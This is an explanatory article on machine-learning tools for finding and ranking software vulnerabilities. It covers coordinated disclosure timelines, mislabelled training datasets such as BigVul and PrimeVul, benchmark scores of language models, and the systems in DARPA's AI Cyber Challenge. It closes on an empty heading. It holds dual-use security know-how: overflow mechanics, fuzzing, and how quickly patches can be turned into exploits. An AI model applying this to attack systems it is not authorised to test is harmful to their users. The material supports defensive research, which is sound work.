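# Machine learning for finding and ranking software vulnerabilities, and databases of exploitable vulnerabilities

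## Software vulnerabilities, exploits and the ways of finding them

Practically all software contains flaws. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could use to break a program's security, for instance to read private data or shut a service down. An exploit is the code or input that uses the flaw. People have searched for vulnerabilities by hand and with automated tools for decades. Machine-learning systems now do a good part of the searching and help defenders decide which known flaws to fix first.

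### The life of one flaw

In an invented example, a free image library reads the captions inside picture files. Each file contains the caption's length, followed by the caption itself. The library reserves memory for 256 characters, then copies in as many characters as the stated length. Its programmer forgot to check that this length is no larger than 256. If a file gives the length as 5,000, the program writes far past the reserved space and overwrites whatever is next to it in memory. The program usually crashes, but with the right contents in the file, an attacker might take control of it.

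Nobody notices the flaw for two years. Meanwhile, other programmers use the library in a messaging app, a photo-sharing website and an office printer's software. Anyone who found the flaw during that time would have a zero-day, a vulnerability that the maintainers do not know about or have not yet fixed.

Then a researcher finds it and writes privately to the volunteers who maintain the library. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF)'s *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* advises projects to prepare for such reports. Its recommended preparations include a reporting channel, a private place to develop the patch, a contact who can assign an identifier, and an "embargo list" of parties who may hear of the flaw early. The volunteers add the missing line and release a new version. A CVE record appears the same day. This public entry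 gives the flaw a standard identifier, so that everyone can be sure they are discussing the same one. Databases such as the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) may then add a severity score, the type of weakness and the affected products, a step practitioners call enrichment.

The patch protects a system only after someone installs it. For this reason, the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled such reports since 1988, places the vendor's update in the middle of the process in *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017). In the invented case, the website's operators install the update that afternoon, and the messaging app's update reaches most phones within days. But the printer needs new firmware, and its owner has never installed any. From the day of the release, the flaw is a known vulnerability, or N-day, and an attacker targeting the printer has a much easier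 job than the researcher had, because the new version shows where the mistake was.

### Present, reachable, exploitable, exploited, severe

News reports and sales material often run these five properties together. Each can hold without the next.

A flaw is present in a product if the product contains the vulnerable code, and reachable if the product can run that code. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, let attackers read a server's memory. Applications that used OpenSSL only to generate random numbers contained the faulty code but never ran it. *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gives this example and lists the reasons a supplier may give for declaring a product unaffected by a known vulnerability. A VEX document is a machine-readable statement of that kind. Establishing that a flaw is present also takes some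 care, because a software bill of materials, the list of a product's components, may include an image library even though the compiler has removed the library's vulnerable caption routine.

Code is exploitable if an attacker can use it under stated conditions, and reachable code is not always exploitable. CISA gives the example of a logging routine that runs only when hardware fails. No outsider can trigger it or give it input. The photo website's missing check would likewise not be exploitable if the site rejected every file with a length above 100 before the library opened it. A verdict that a vulnerability is not exploitable is only an assertion by whoever wrote the VEX document. It also covers one vulnerability at a time, while many attackers chain several together. For example, a second flaw that let someone get files past the website's filter would make the missing check exploitable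 again.

As far as anyone can tell, most published vulnerabilities are never exploited in the wild. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* reports that attackers used 422 of the more than 40,000 new vulnerabilities that the security firm VulnCheck counted in 2025. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, cites a study that put the share at 5%. Part of the difference may be that newer vulnerabilities have had less time to attract attackers. Both figures include only observed attacks, so the true shares could be higher. Both are also shares of all published vulnerabilities, not just the exploitable ones.

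The usual measure of a vulnerability's severity is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Its base score combines how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw with how much damage would result. If the missing length check gave an attacker full control, it would score 9.8 under version 3.1 on a website that accepts pictures from anybody, and 8.8 if visitors had to log in first. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as high, and 9.0 or more as critical.

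NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that CVSS is not a measure of risk. The base score leaves out whether anyone is attacking the flaw and what the software does in a particular organisation. CVSS has further metrics for both, but NVD staff assess only the base ones. When a vendor withholds details, the staff assume the worst, so a vulnerability with no published information gets a 10.0. A flaw that leaks a few bytes of memory may score only 5.3, a "medium", but attackers may still combine it with other flaws.

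### Static analysis and fuzzing

Static analysis means examining code for flaws without running it. A simple tool applies rules, such as "flag any copy whose length comes from outside the program and isn't checked before the copy". That rule would catch the caption routine, even if the routine ran only once a year. It would also flag a harmless copy if the length was checked in another file and the tool failed to connect the two. The tool misses flaws that nobody has written a rule for. If a web shop shows one customer's invoices to another, every line of its code may look ordinary, because only the designers know who is allowed to read what.

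Fuzzing instead runs the program on many generated inputs to find those that make it fail. Barton Miller and colleagues proposed it in 1990. A fuzzer that keeps altering valid picture files will eventually put a large number in the length field and crash the library. The developer then has a file that reproduces the fault, which is better evidence than a warning from a rule. The crash does not show that the fault is exploitable, since many faults let an attacker do nothing more than crash the program.

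Google's free service OSS-Fuzz continuously fuzzes open-source software. According to *Raise or Check?* (2026), it rebuilds each project once a day by default, fuzzes it, checks that old bugs have stayed fixed, and reports which lines of code the test inputs reached. It covered 1,320 projects in August 2025. *Does Programming Language Matter?* (2026) credits it with helping to find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs since 2016.

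A fuzzer can only find faults in code that its inputs reach, and reaching new code gets steadily harder. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a seven-day experiment in which coverage, the share of code reached, grew roughly with the logarithm of time. At that rate, extending a run from four days to eight reaches about as much new code as extending it from one day to two, but takes four times as much extra computing. Fuzzing also depends on a visible failure, and the web shop with the leaking invoices does not crash. Testers can sometimes get round this by writing a check for wrong answers, and Google (2017) reported that OSS-Fuzz had caught an arithmetic error in OpenSSL as well as memory faults. But GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes serious vulnerabilities in mature projects that had been enrolled in OSS-Fuzz for years.

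### What learning systems do

A classifier takes a piece of code, typically one function, and labels it vulnerable or safe. Its developers train it on past examples instead of writing rules, hoping it will pick up patterns no one thought to write down. Given only the caption routine, it cannot determine whether another part of the program has already limited the length.

An agent, a language model that uses tools over many steps, can search for every call to a routine, build the library, run it on a test file and attach any resulting crash to its report. It costs more to run per function than a classifier, and its output is a claim in prose that a maintainer has to read. A file that reproduces the crash makes the claim quick to check, but without one a maintainer can spend an afternoon on a confident, mistaken report.

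Other systems rank vulnerabilities that already have CVE records by how likely attackers are to exploit them. The best known is the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates each day the probability that each vulnerability will be exploited in the next 30 days. For an organization with a thousand unpatched vulnerabilities and a small staff, this ranking may be more useful than finding new ones.

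### False positives, precision and recall

Suppose a program has 1,000 functions, of which 20 are vulnerable, and a tool flags 50. Of those 50, 15 are vulnerable and 35 are false positives. The tool has missed the other 5 vulnerable functions.

Precision is the share of flagged items that are real, here 15 out of 50, or 30%. Recall is the share of real items that the tool flagged, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. Raising one tends to lower the other. A tool that flagged everything would have 100% recall but only 2% precision.

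Accuracy is close to useless as a measure here. The tool was wrong about 40 of the 1,000 functions, which makes it 96% accurate, but a tool that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate.

Precision also depends on how rare the flaws are. If the same tool checks a program of 10,000 functions, of which 20 are again vulnerable, and errs at the same rates, it still finds 15 of them but raises about 356 false alarms. Its precision falls to 4% only because there is more harmless code to flag by mistake. Precision measured on a test set in which half the functions are vulnerable is therefore a poor guide to precision on real software, where the proportion is far lower.

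Nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains, so researchers can measure recall only against flaws that they planted or that someone had already found. The same definitions apply to a ranking system, with "attackers used it" in place of "vulnerable".

### Coordinated disclosure, and what a patch gives away

Coordinated disclosure is the practice of telling those who can fix a flaw before telling everyone else. In the CERT Coordination Center's description, those involved keep working out the next step and the next person to inform, and the process ends when neither remains. Finders usually set a deadline for publication, because a vendor under no pressure may fail to act on a report while users remain exposed. If the deadline passes before the fix is ready, attackers learn of a flaw that users cannot yet fix.

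From 2021, Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and users another 30 days to install the fix before the team published the details. The extra month made sense only if attackers could not easily work out the flaw from the patch. But anyone with both versions of a program can compare them, and in the invented library the only difference is a line that checks a length against 256. Skilled people have long done this by hand. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, argues that language models have made it so fast that assuming zero time between patch and exploit is "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior". In November 2026 Project Zero dropped the extra month, and it now publishes 90 days after the report, whether or not the flaw is fixed, with few exceptions. The period falls to 60 days in February 2027 and to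 30 in January 2028.

Three days later the AI developer Anthropic shortened its own disclosure window, which had also been 90 days. For reports from January 2027 onward, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) allows 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 for the rest. The main reason is that when one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so keeping the bug secret leaves less time to fix it than before. Anthropic reports that the rate of rediscovery is rising but publishes no figure.

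The two policies differ on severity. Silvanovich rejects it as a basis for deadlines because attackers are no more likely to discover a flaw with a high score. That seems right, but the harm attackers can do with a flaw does depend on its severity, and vendors warned Project Zero that an aggressive deadline could lead them to fix its reports before worse flaws from other sources. The policies also differ on when to share full technical details. Anthropic waits 30 days after a patch, while Silvanovich thinks such a wait creates a false sense of secrecy. If she is right about how fast attackers work, the wait probably hinders only the less capable ones.

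Shorter deadlines alone do not help the owner of the printer. Silvanovich calls the time between a fix's release and its installation the "patch gap", and wants vendors to shorten it or protect users another way in the meantime. For flaws that affect many products at once, one option is to warn selected organisations before the patch is released. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response* (Zorz, 2026) describes such a proposal by OpenAI. Maintainers and researchers first confirm the flaw and test a fix. Distributors, hosting providers and security firms then get time to prepare, followed by governments and then a wider group, and support continues after the release. Each organisation would receive only the information its job requires, which for some includes a working exploit. Each additional recipient increases the risk of a leak, and OpenAI concedes that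 "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability."

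## Classifiers trained on labelled code: the PrimeVul dataset

In most academic work on finding vulnerabilities with machine learning, a model reads a single function without its surrounding code and classifies it as vulnerable or not. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, surveyed 81 papers from leading security and software-engineering venues between 2020 and 2024 and found that 88% defined the task this way. The best published detector scored 96% on BigVul, one of the two most popular datasets. Doubts about such scores led to the creation of PrimeVul, a 2024 dataset that has since become the field's usual benchmark.

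### Where the labels come from

Training takes thousands of examples, and having experts read that much code is too expensive. Researchers instead collect commits (recorded changes to a project) that fix known vulnerabilities. When one of these commits changes a function, they label the old version "vulnerable" and the new version "safe". They also label the functions that the commit left unchanged "safe". They then set aside part of the collection as a test set, train a model on the rest, and count how often its answers on the test set match the labels.

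However, a fix often changes more than the faulty code. Suppose the volunteers had repaired the caption routine in the invented image library by making each caller pass it the size of the reserved memory. Their commit might change the routine, six functions that call it, and the spacing in one other function. All eight would be labelled "vulnerable", seven of them wrongly.

*Top Score on the Wrong Exam* measured how common this is. Two of its three authors spent more than 150 hours checking 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of three datasets, and found a real vulnerability in 39 from BigVul, 47 from Devign and 65 from DiverseVul. Knock-on changes like those to the six callers explained about half of the wrong labels in BigVul, and unrelated tidying explained another third. In Devign, more than half of the wrong labels came from commits that fixed no vulnerability, because Devign's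 creators had picked commits by searching the commit messages for security-related words.

Wrong labels can inflate a detector's score. The test set contains the same kind of error as the training set, so a model that learns to recognise functions that tend to turn up in security commits is marked correct for flagging them, even when they are not vulnerable. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) measured this effect. An agent running Claude Opus 5 rebuilt old versions of programs and ran 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable to check whether the supposed flaws occurred. Zhang and Chen then rescored existing detectors against the corrected labels, and LineVul's precision on BigVul fell from 91% to 47%. Part of that fall comes from other changes to the test set. With the relabelled functions left out, precision is 76%, so the drop from 76% to 47% is due to functions that LineVul flagged and the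 agent cleared.

Duplicates inflate scores more directly, because a model can correctly classify a function it has memorised from the training set. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) compared the vulnerable functions in several test sets with the matching training sets, ignoring differences in spacing. They found that 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions in BigVul and 18.9% of those in CVEfixes were exact copies of functions in the training set.

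Splitting the data randomly causes a similar problem. The training set may contain the fixed version of a function whose vulnerable version is in the test set. A random split also divides commits between the two sets. A programmer who finds the same mistake in five places usually fixes all five at once, and a random split will probably put four of them in the training set and the fifth in the test set, where it is very easy to classify. In real use, a detector has to judge new code after seeing only old code.

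### How Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul

PrimeVul combines four older datasets (BigVul, CrossVul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul). It leaves out Devign because so many of Devign's commits had nothing to do with security. After deduplication, a function counts as vulnerable only if the security commit changed no other function, or if the flaw's description in the National Vulnerability Database named either the function or a file in which the commit changed only that function. PrimeVul excludes commits in which no function qualified. It contains 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 safe functions in C and C++, from 755 projects.

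A flaw that spans several functions will seldom meet either of PrimeVul's conditions, so the dataset is skewed towards flaws that can be fixed in one place. Those should be easier for a model that sees one function at a time, so the low scores on PrimeVul are stronger evidence of such models' weakness.

The labels have held up well. This table gives the share of "vulnerable" labels that various audits upheld. In the first column, Ding and colleagues checked Devign and PrimeVul themselves and took the figures for BigVul and DiverseVul from an earlier audit by DiverseVul's creators:

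| Dataset | Reported by Ding and colleagues, small samples | Risse and colleagues, 100 each | Zhang and Chen, all functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 24% | 47% | not tested |
| BigVul | 25% | 39% | 40% |
| DiverseVul | 60% | 65% | 56% |
| PrimeVul | 86% to 92%, depending on the condition | not tested | 92% |

The audits used different criteria for a correct label. Zhang and Chen upheld a label if running the function exposed any real defect, even one that differed from the CVE record or that no attacker could reach. They and Risse's team both reached a decision on 92 BigVul functions and agreed on 71. In 17 of the 21 disagreements, the agent found a defect in a function that Risse's team considered secure. The labels not counted as correct in the last column include undecided ones as well as wrong ones. In DiverseVul, the agent rejected only 11% and left most of the remainder undecided.

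Ding's team also changed how models are tested. They sorted the functions by date and used the oldest 80% for training, the next 10% for tuning and the newest 10% for testing, keeping all functions from the same commit in the same set. They also assembled 5,480 pairs, each made up of a vulnerable function and its fixed version, which share at least 80% of their text. A model gets a pair right only if it flags the vulnerable version and not the fixed one. The two versions of the caption routine would differ by one line, so a model that had only learned that code for copying text is often dangerous would flag both.

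### Ninety true alarms among 585

Their other addition, the Vulnerability Detection Score, deals with the rarity of flaws. Suppose a project has 10,000 functions, of which 1% are vulnerable, and a detector catches 90% of the vulnerable ones while raising a false alarm on 5% of the rest. It flags 90 vulnerable functions and 495 harmless ones, so 15% of its 585 alarms are real. If developers spent 15 minutes on each alarm, the limit that Risse's reviewers set themselves, they would need 146 hours and spend 124 of them on harmless code. On a test set of 100 vulnerable and 100 harmless functions, the same detector would raise 90 true alarms and 5 false ones, so 95% of its alarms would be real.

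The usual score in this field is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall (twice their product divided by their sum). The detector above has an F1 of 26% on the project and 92% on the balanced test set. Ding and colleagues object that F1 combines missed flaws and false alarms into a single penalty, even though false alarms are what make a tool unusable. Their own score is the share of vulnerable functions that a detector misses when it is set to flag no more than 0.5% of harmless functions, so lower is better. They acknowledge that the 0.5% limit is a matter of judgement. In the example, it would cut the false alarms from 495 to about 50.

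### From 68% to 3%

Ding and colleagues trained StarCoder2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on BigVul. Its F1 score was 68.26% on BigVul's test set and 3.09% on PrimeVul's. Its accuracy was higher on PrimeVul, at 97.1% compared with 96.2% on BigVul, because nearly all the functions in PrimeVul's test set are safe and the model labelled nearly all of them safe.

The comparison is a little unfair because the model was trained on BigVul's bad labels. It reached an F1 of 18.05% when trained on PrimeVul instead. Vulnerable functions are also rarer in PrimeVul's test set (2.7%, against about 4.5% in BigVul), which lowers any detector's F1. This difference alone, however, would only reduce the F1 of a detector with 68% precision and 68% recall on BigVul to about 61%.

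Even after training on PrimeVul, StarCoder2 missed 90% of the vulnerable functions at the permitted false-alarm rate. It found about 72 of the 695 vulnerable functions in the test set, while wrongly flagging up to 126 of the 25,216 safe ones. It got 2.3% of the pairs right and called both versions safe in 88%. Larger models did not do visibly better than smaller ones, and one with 60 million parameters had an F1 score of 19.7%. Penalising missed flaws more heavily during training helped only slightly. GPT-4, when told to reason step by step, got 12.9% of the pairs right, fewer than random guessing did.

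Later classifiers have done better, though the earlier scores were low. In *Learning to Focus* (2025), Zheng, Qian and colleagues trained a model to pick out the suspicious lines of a function before classifying it, and report an average improvement in F1 of 164%. This gain is relative, so an F1 of 10% would rise to 26%. Zhang and Chen retrained five detectors on a merged, corrected collection in which 3% of the functions are vulnerable. The best detector found 40% of the flaws, and 45% of its alarms were correct. In the project of 10,000 functions, where flaws are a third as common, the same detector would find 40 of the 100 flaws and raise about 148 false alarms.

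### Judging a function without its callers

A function can be correctly labelled as vulnerable even if its code alone doesn't show that it is. Risse's reviewers read 300 functions, of which 151 were vulnerable, and found that none of the 151 could be identified as vulnerable from the function alone. In about half, the vulnerability depended on the behaviour of another function, and in most of the rest, on the values that callers pass in. For example, one function in DiverseVul divides by a number it receives, which is a vulnerability only if some caller can pass it a zero.

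The reviewers then took 90 functions labelled secure and tried to invent surrounding code that would make them vulnerable. They managed it for 82.

A classifier can get most of the way to the 96% F1 of the best published detector on BigVul using word counts alone. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the counts of words in each function, ignoring their order, and it scored 86%. On Devign it scored 62%, against a best of 68%, and on DiverseVul 11%, against 48%. Training and testing took half an hour on a laptop.

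The BigVul result is hard to explain away. The Devign result is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly half of Devign's functions are labelled vulnerable, so a detector that flagged every function would have an F1 of about 65%. Word counts clearly do not account for the published scores on DiverseVul. Risse and colleagues have shown that a high score on BigVul does not require understanding code, though they concede that they have not proved that any published detector works by spotting words.

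They go further and call the yes-or-no task ill-defined, which seems too strong. A function that copies data without checking its length is riskier than one that checks, even if nobody can be sure about either, and a detector that ranked the riskier functions first for a reviewer would be useful. The test applied to the 90 secure functions was also easy to meet, because many ordinary functions will break if a caller passes them absurd input. Still, the finding means that a detector working this way can only estimate the probability that a function is vulnerable. Ding and colleagues had reached much the same view, writing that the task may amount to "asking an impossible question". They kept details of each commit so that others could recover the surrounding code.

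*Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) reports that giving language models a function's callers, or the functions it calls, did not consistently improve their accuracy. For C, the models did best with the function alone. One possible reason is that most of the added code is irrelevant. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) describes a system that selects the relevant callers, called functions and shared variables, then trains a model to reason about them. Its developers have released this context for 23,904 labelled functions, including functions from PrimeVul.

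### What the paired tests measure

By 2026 researchers were testing general-purpose language models on this task and had published several more sets of pairs. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, September 2026) tested seven models on six sets of pairs, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8, both since superseded. It also tested 61 smaller open models on 1,000 pairs from one of the sets. Each model judged each function three times, and the majority verdict counted as its answer.

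The seven models got between 6% and 25% of pairs right, depending on the model and the set. Their F1 scores on the same answers ranged from 36% to 68%. F1 correlated strongly with flagging both versions of a pair (rank correlation +0.86) but only very weakly with getting pairs right (+0.16, within the margin of error of zero).

A detector that ignores the code and flags each function with probability p has a recall of p. Half of the functions in a set of pairs are vulnerable, so its precision is ½ and its F1 is 2p/(1+2p). This F1 rises with p, reaching 67% when the detector flags everything. GPT-5.2 also had an F1 of 67% on the set of 1,000 pairs. It flagged both versions in 82% of the pairs and labelled both correctly in 11%.

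The imaginary detector gets a pair right with probability p(1−p), and is equally likely to get it backwards, clearing the vulnerable version and flagging the fixed one. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the backwards pairs from the correct ones, so that any detector that ignores the code scores zero on average. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got 21% of the 1,000 pairs right, against 18% for Claude Opus 4.8. But it also got 11% backwards, against 2% for Opus, so Opus scores higher after the subtraction, by 16 points to 10. For 37 of the 68 models, the difference between correct and backwards pairs was indistinguishable from zero.

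However, 64 of the 68 models gave both versions of a pair the same answer more often than independent guesses would have, so they were not guessing. Their verdicts seem to depend on the text that the two versions share, and the patch seldom changes them. Flipping a coin for each version would get 25% of pairs right, more than 65 of the 68 models did, because it would give the two versions different answers more often.

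Missing context must explain some of this, and nobody has measured how well people do on these pairs. But the function's text holds some usable information. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a simple linear classifier on the models' internal activations to pick the vulnerable version of each pair. On pairs of nearly equal length, it was typically right 78% of the time. For the six models where they made the comparison, the models' own verdicts were correct for 50% to 57% of all pairs. The classifier may mostly have been recognising what a patch looks like, since its success rate fell to about 55% where a patch removed code instead of adding it.

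Another possibility is that the models know too little about past vulnerabilities. To address this, retrieval-augmented detectors look up similar flaws, or descriptions of them, before answering. Kaniewski, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal*, found 31 studies of such systems, but only six had published enough for others to run their systems. They tested five of these systems on PrimeVul's pairs, using 22 open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The best combination of system and model got 22% of pairs right. With Llama-3.1-8B, one system had an F1 of 67% but got almost no pairs right, because it flagged nearly everything as vulnerable.

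Then they made the lookup almost perfect by building its knowledge base from the test set, so that it always contained an entry about the flaw in question. The average rose to 51% and the best model reached 73%. Missing knowledge was therefore part of the problem, but even with the relevant entry available, these models often failed to tell whether the code still had the flaw. Larger models might do better, but this experiment did not include any.

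The highest result on PrimeVul's pairs that Cichoń and Dmitruk found in the literature is 64%. It came from a system of several cooperating agents that first writes out how the code should behave.

### Agents that can read the whole project

An agent reviewing a whole project can look up a function's callers and run the program, so low scores on isolated functions don't limit what it can find. Zhang and Chen's agent showed that 20,510 of the labelled functions were defective by running them, which took about 20 minutes each and cost $60,000 in total, but it was given the patches, which showed where to look. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) ran 24 combinations of model and agent software, without that help, on a production codebase whose flaws were not yet public, and confirmed 265 distinct security faults.

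The false-alarm calculation also applies to agents. The most productive combination in Galea Curmi and Wilde's study found 60% of the 265 faults over two runs, but all 24 combinations may have missed other faults, so its recall may be lower than 60%.

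## Automated finding and repair: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. It wanted automatic systems to secure the open-source software that hospitals, utilities and banks rely on, because human experts are slow, expensive and few. To guard against false alarms, DARPA required competing systems to provide an input that caused a crash for every flaw they claimed to have found. It awarded more points for repairing flaws than for finding them.

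Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final. In the summer of 2025, their systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each finalist could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The winner received $4 million, and all seven had to release their systems as open-source software.

### The planted flaws

The organisers took 24 real projects, ranging from a small photo-metadata library to the network analyser Wireshark, which has 4.9 million lines of code. They planted 63 vulnerabilities, 40 in C code and 23 in Java. Most were new flaws modelled on old ones, so that they could not have been in any language model's training data. DARPA kept the altered code out of the projects' public versions.

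In some tasks, a system had 12 hours to search a whole codebase. In others, it had six hours to examine a proposed change to a codebase, and only flaws that the change introduced or exposed counted. Thirty of the 63 planted flaws were in tasks of the second kind, with changes of at most 1,407 lines, so for nearly half of the planted flaws the change showed roughly where to look. The organisers also included eight tasks with no planted flaw to see whether the systems would find real flaws, which also scored.

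### Evidence for a find and for a patch

Each scored project came with harnesses, small test programs that pass input to one part of the software. Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), a team claimed a find by naming a harness and submitting an input. The organisers ran the input, and the find counted if it reliably caused a crash and the fault lay in the project rather than the harness. For the invented image library, a team would submit a picture file with an excessive caption length. The crash would prove that the flaw is present and that the harness can reach it, but not that it is exploitable.

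A patch had to pass more tests. The organisers applied it, rebuilt the program and ran functional tests, including some they had written themselves. Then they replayed every crashing input that they or any team had produced for the same flaw. If a patch to the image library rejected only captions of exactly 5,000 characters, another team's file with a 6,000-character caption would expose it. The rules also banned sham repairs. For example, if a program freed the same memory twice, a team could not fix it by deleting every instruction that frees memory. People also reviewed the patches after the round.

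Finding a vulnerability earned a system up to 2 points, and patching one earned up to 6. Correctly judging whether a static-analysis warning was true earned up to 1 point. Each of these values fell steadily to half by the deadline. A system that correctly matched its patch to its crashing input earned a bonus of half their combined value, but it lost points for a wrong match. For example, a system that submitted a crash immediately, submitted a good patch halfway through the task and matched the two correctly would earn 2 points for the crash, 4.5 for the patch and a bonus of 3.25.

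The organisers multiplied each task's total by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of submissions that were accurate. This reduced the total by a negligible amount at 90% accuracy, by 6% at 50%, and by 32% at 25%. The penalty is lenient, because a maintainer who got one bad patch for every good one would probably soon stop reading them.

### Combining fuzzers with language models

Most finalists ran two searches in parallel. The first relied mainly on fuzzers, and language models wrote small programs to generate starting inputs in the right format or to get the fuzzer past a check where it was stuck. In the second, language models, often with static-analysis tools, listed suspicious places in the code and discarded the unlikely ones. An agent then tried to produce a crashing input for each remaining place. Five teams passed the agent's attempts, including the failures, to the fuzzers, since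 a few random changes might make an input that nearly worked cause a crash.

Organisers and competitors, including members of the winning team, later studied the results together in *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026). To measure what fuzzing alone could have found, they ran ordinary fuzzers on the harnesses that led to planted flaws, for up to six hours each on 16 processor cores, and repeated this three times. The fuzzers found 34 of the 63 flaws: 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Inputs to the Java programs had to follow stricter formats. Many of the Java flaws also made the program hang or run out of memory, and fuzzers are poorly suited to finding flaws of that kind.

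The finalists found 22 flaws that these fuzzers had missed, 15 of them in tasks that showed the system a code change. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to language models, because three teams that had added little else to ordinary fuzzing each found several. Some of the 22 flaws could be triggered only by a valid PDF or spreadsheet. Others could be reached only after the program decompressed the input or compared it with a text pattern. Random alterations almost never produce such inputs, but a model can work out the format from the code. The models failed where an input had to pass through several exact steps of encryption.

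Fuzzing still found many of the flaws. The team 42-b3yond-6ug relied mainly on fuzzers and spent only $1,100 on language models, largely to generate starting inputs. It earned points for 41 flaws, two fewer than the winner, which spent $29,400 on models.

The contribution of static analysis is harder to establish, because it mostly flagged possible vulnerabilities for the models to check, and nobody has rerun the finalists' systems without it. Two teams also used it to direct their fuzzers towards suspicious code, but in the tasks based on code changes this found nothing that the other teams had missed.

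### Atlantis and FuzzingBrain

Team Atlanta, a large group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won the competition. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's system, which had three bug-finding modules, one for C, one for Java and one for both, so that one might catch a flaw that another missed. Atlantis also had eight patching agents with different designs, and it stopped once one produced a patch that passed the system's checks. The team planned to spend about three quarters of its model budget on finding flaws and a quarter on repairing them.

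FuzzingBrain, which came fourth, had a much simpler structure and relied more on language models. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Woodcock and colleagues, 2025) reports that FuzzingBrain found 28 flaws, six of which were real and previously unknown. The system ran ordinary fuzzers alongside 23 scripts, each prompting a model in a different way. Language models had written over 90% of its code. Once half the time for a task had passed, it could also submit patches for suspected flaws it had failed to trigger.

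| | Atlantis | FuzzingBrain |
|---|---|---|
| Points | 392.8 | 153.7 |
| Flaws found, planted or real | 43 | 28 |
| Patches accepted | 31 of 37 | 14 of 60 |
| Spent on computing | $73,900 | $63,200 |
| Spent on language models | $29,400 | $12,200 |

These results don't show which of the two designs is better, because they also depended on implementation and reliability. FuzzingBrain's rejected patches came in bursts on one or two tasks, probably because it ran many attempts in parallel without removing duplicates. Much of Atlantis's lead came from continuing to run while the second- and third-placed systems, from the security firms Trail of Bits and Theori, largely stopped scoring partway through. The likely trigger was Wireshark, whose compiled harnesses filled about a terabyte of disk. Another finalist, Lacrosse, stopped working after its scheduler ran out of memory. Zhang and colleagues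 estimate that a system combining ordinary fuzzing with a basic patching agent would have finished in the top three if it had run reliably throughout.

### Results, time and cost

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43. The patched flaws were 68% of all those planted and 80% of those found, although the announcement describes the 68% as a share of those found. Figures of 77% found and 61% patched also circulate because DARPA at first counted 70 planted flaws.

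In the semifinal in August 2024, the systems found 37% of the flaws and patched 25%; DARPA (2024) reported 22 found and 15 patched. The improvement by the final was large, but the two rounds used different projects and flaws, and the rules had changed. In the semifinal, a team could score for a patch only if it had itself found an input that crashed the program, which held back systems that were better at repairing flaws than at finding them.

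The 86% also combines the results of seven systems. Atlantis scored for 43 flaws, which would be 68% of the planted flaws if all 43 had been planted.

Teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. DARPA put the average cost at $152 per task. Its slides, available as Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, define this as the cost of one success, which could be a find, a patch, a judged warning or a correct match. That figure is hard to reproduce. The slides give total spending of $359,000, and the submission statistics in *SoK* imply about 430 scoring successes, or roughly $830 each. Counting only the $82,000 spent on language models gives about $190 each. DARPA may have left out most of the computing costs, or counted duplicates as separate successes (Lacrosse produced over 1,200 crashing inputs for a single flaw).

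Atlantis spent about $3,300 per accepted patch, including the cost of finding the flaws, and Trail of Bits' Buttercup spent about $2,100. Neither figure includes the cost of the two years of development, for which each team received $100,000 of computing and $150,000 of model credits.

### How far planted flaws stand for natural ones

For one task, DARPA's *Littoral Bonsai*, the organisers planted four flaws in systemd, a program that starts and manages services on Linux. All four were "trivially fuzzable", according to their notes. The organisers wanted to see whether a system could recognise that different crashes had the same cause and repair it. Two of the flaws re-created old bugs that OSS-Fuzz had caught. Another was a disguised backdoor, which a system could simply delete.

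The 86% probably overstates the share of flaws these systems would find in mature code. Natural flaws in a well-tested project have survived whatever fuzzing the project has had, while even a routine fuzzing run may catch a newly planted one. The figure also leaves out faults with no visible failure, like the one in the invented web shop. But planting the flaws did allow the organisers to measure recall.

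The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted, which are better evidence about natural flaws. In August 2025 DARPA reported 18 of these, 12 in Java and 6 in C, compared with one in the semifinal. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects, and the systems had patched 12 of those flaws. The Java majority in DARPA's count is surprising, given how badly ordinary fuzzers did on the planted Java flaws. Perhaps years of fuzzing had already removed the easier flaws from the C projects. The share of unplanted flaws that the systems find is unknown.

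### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

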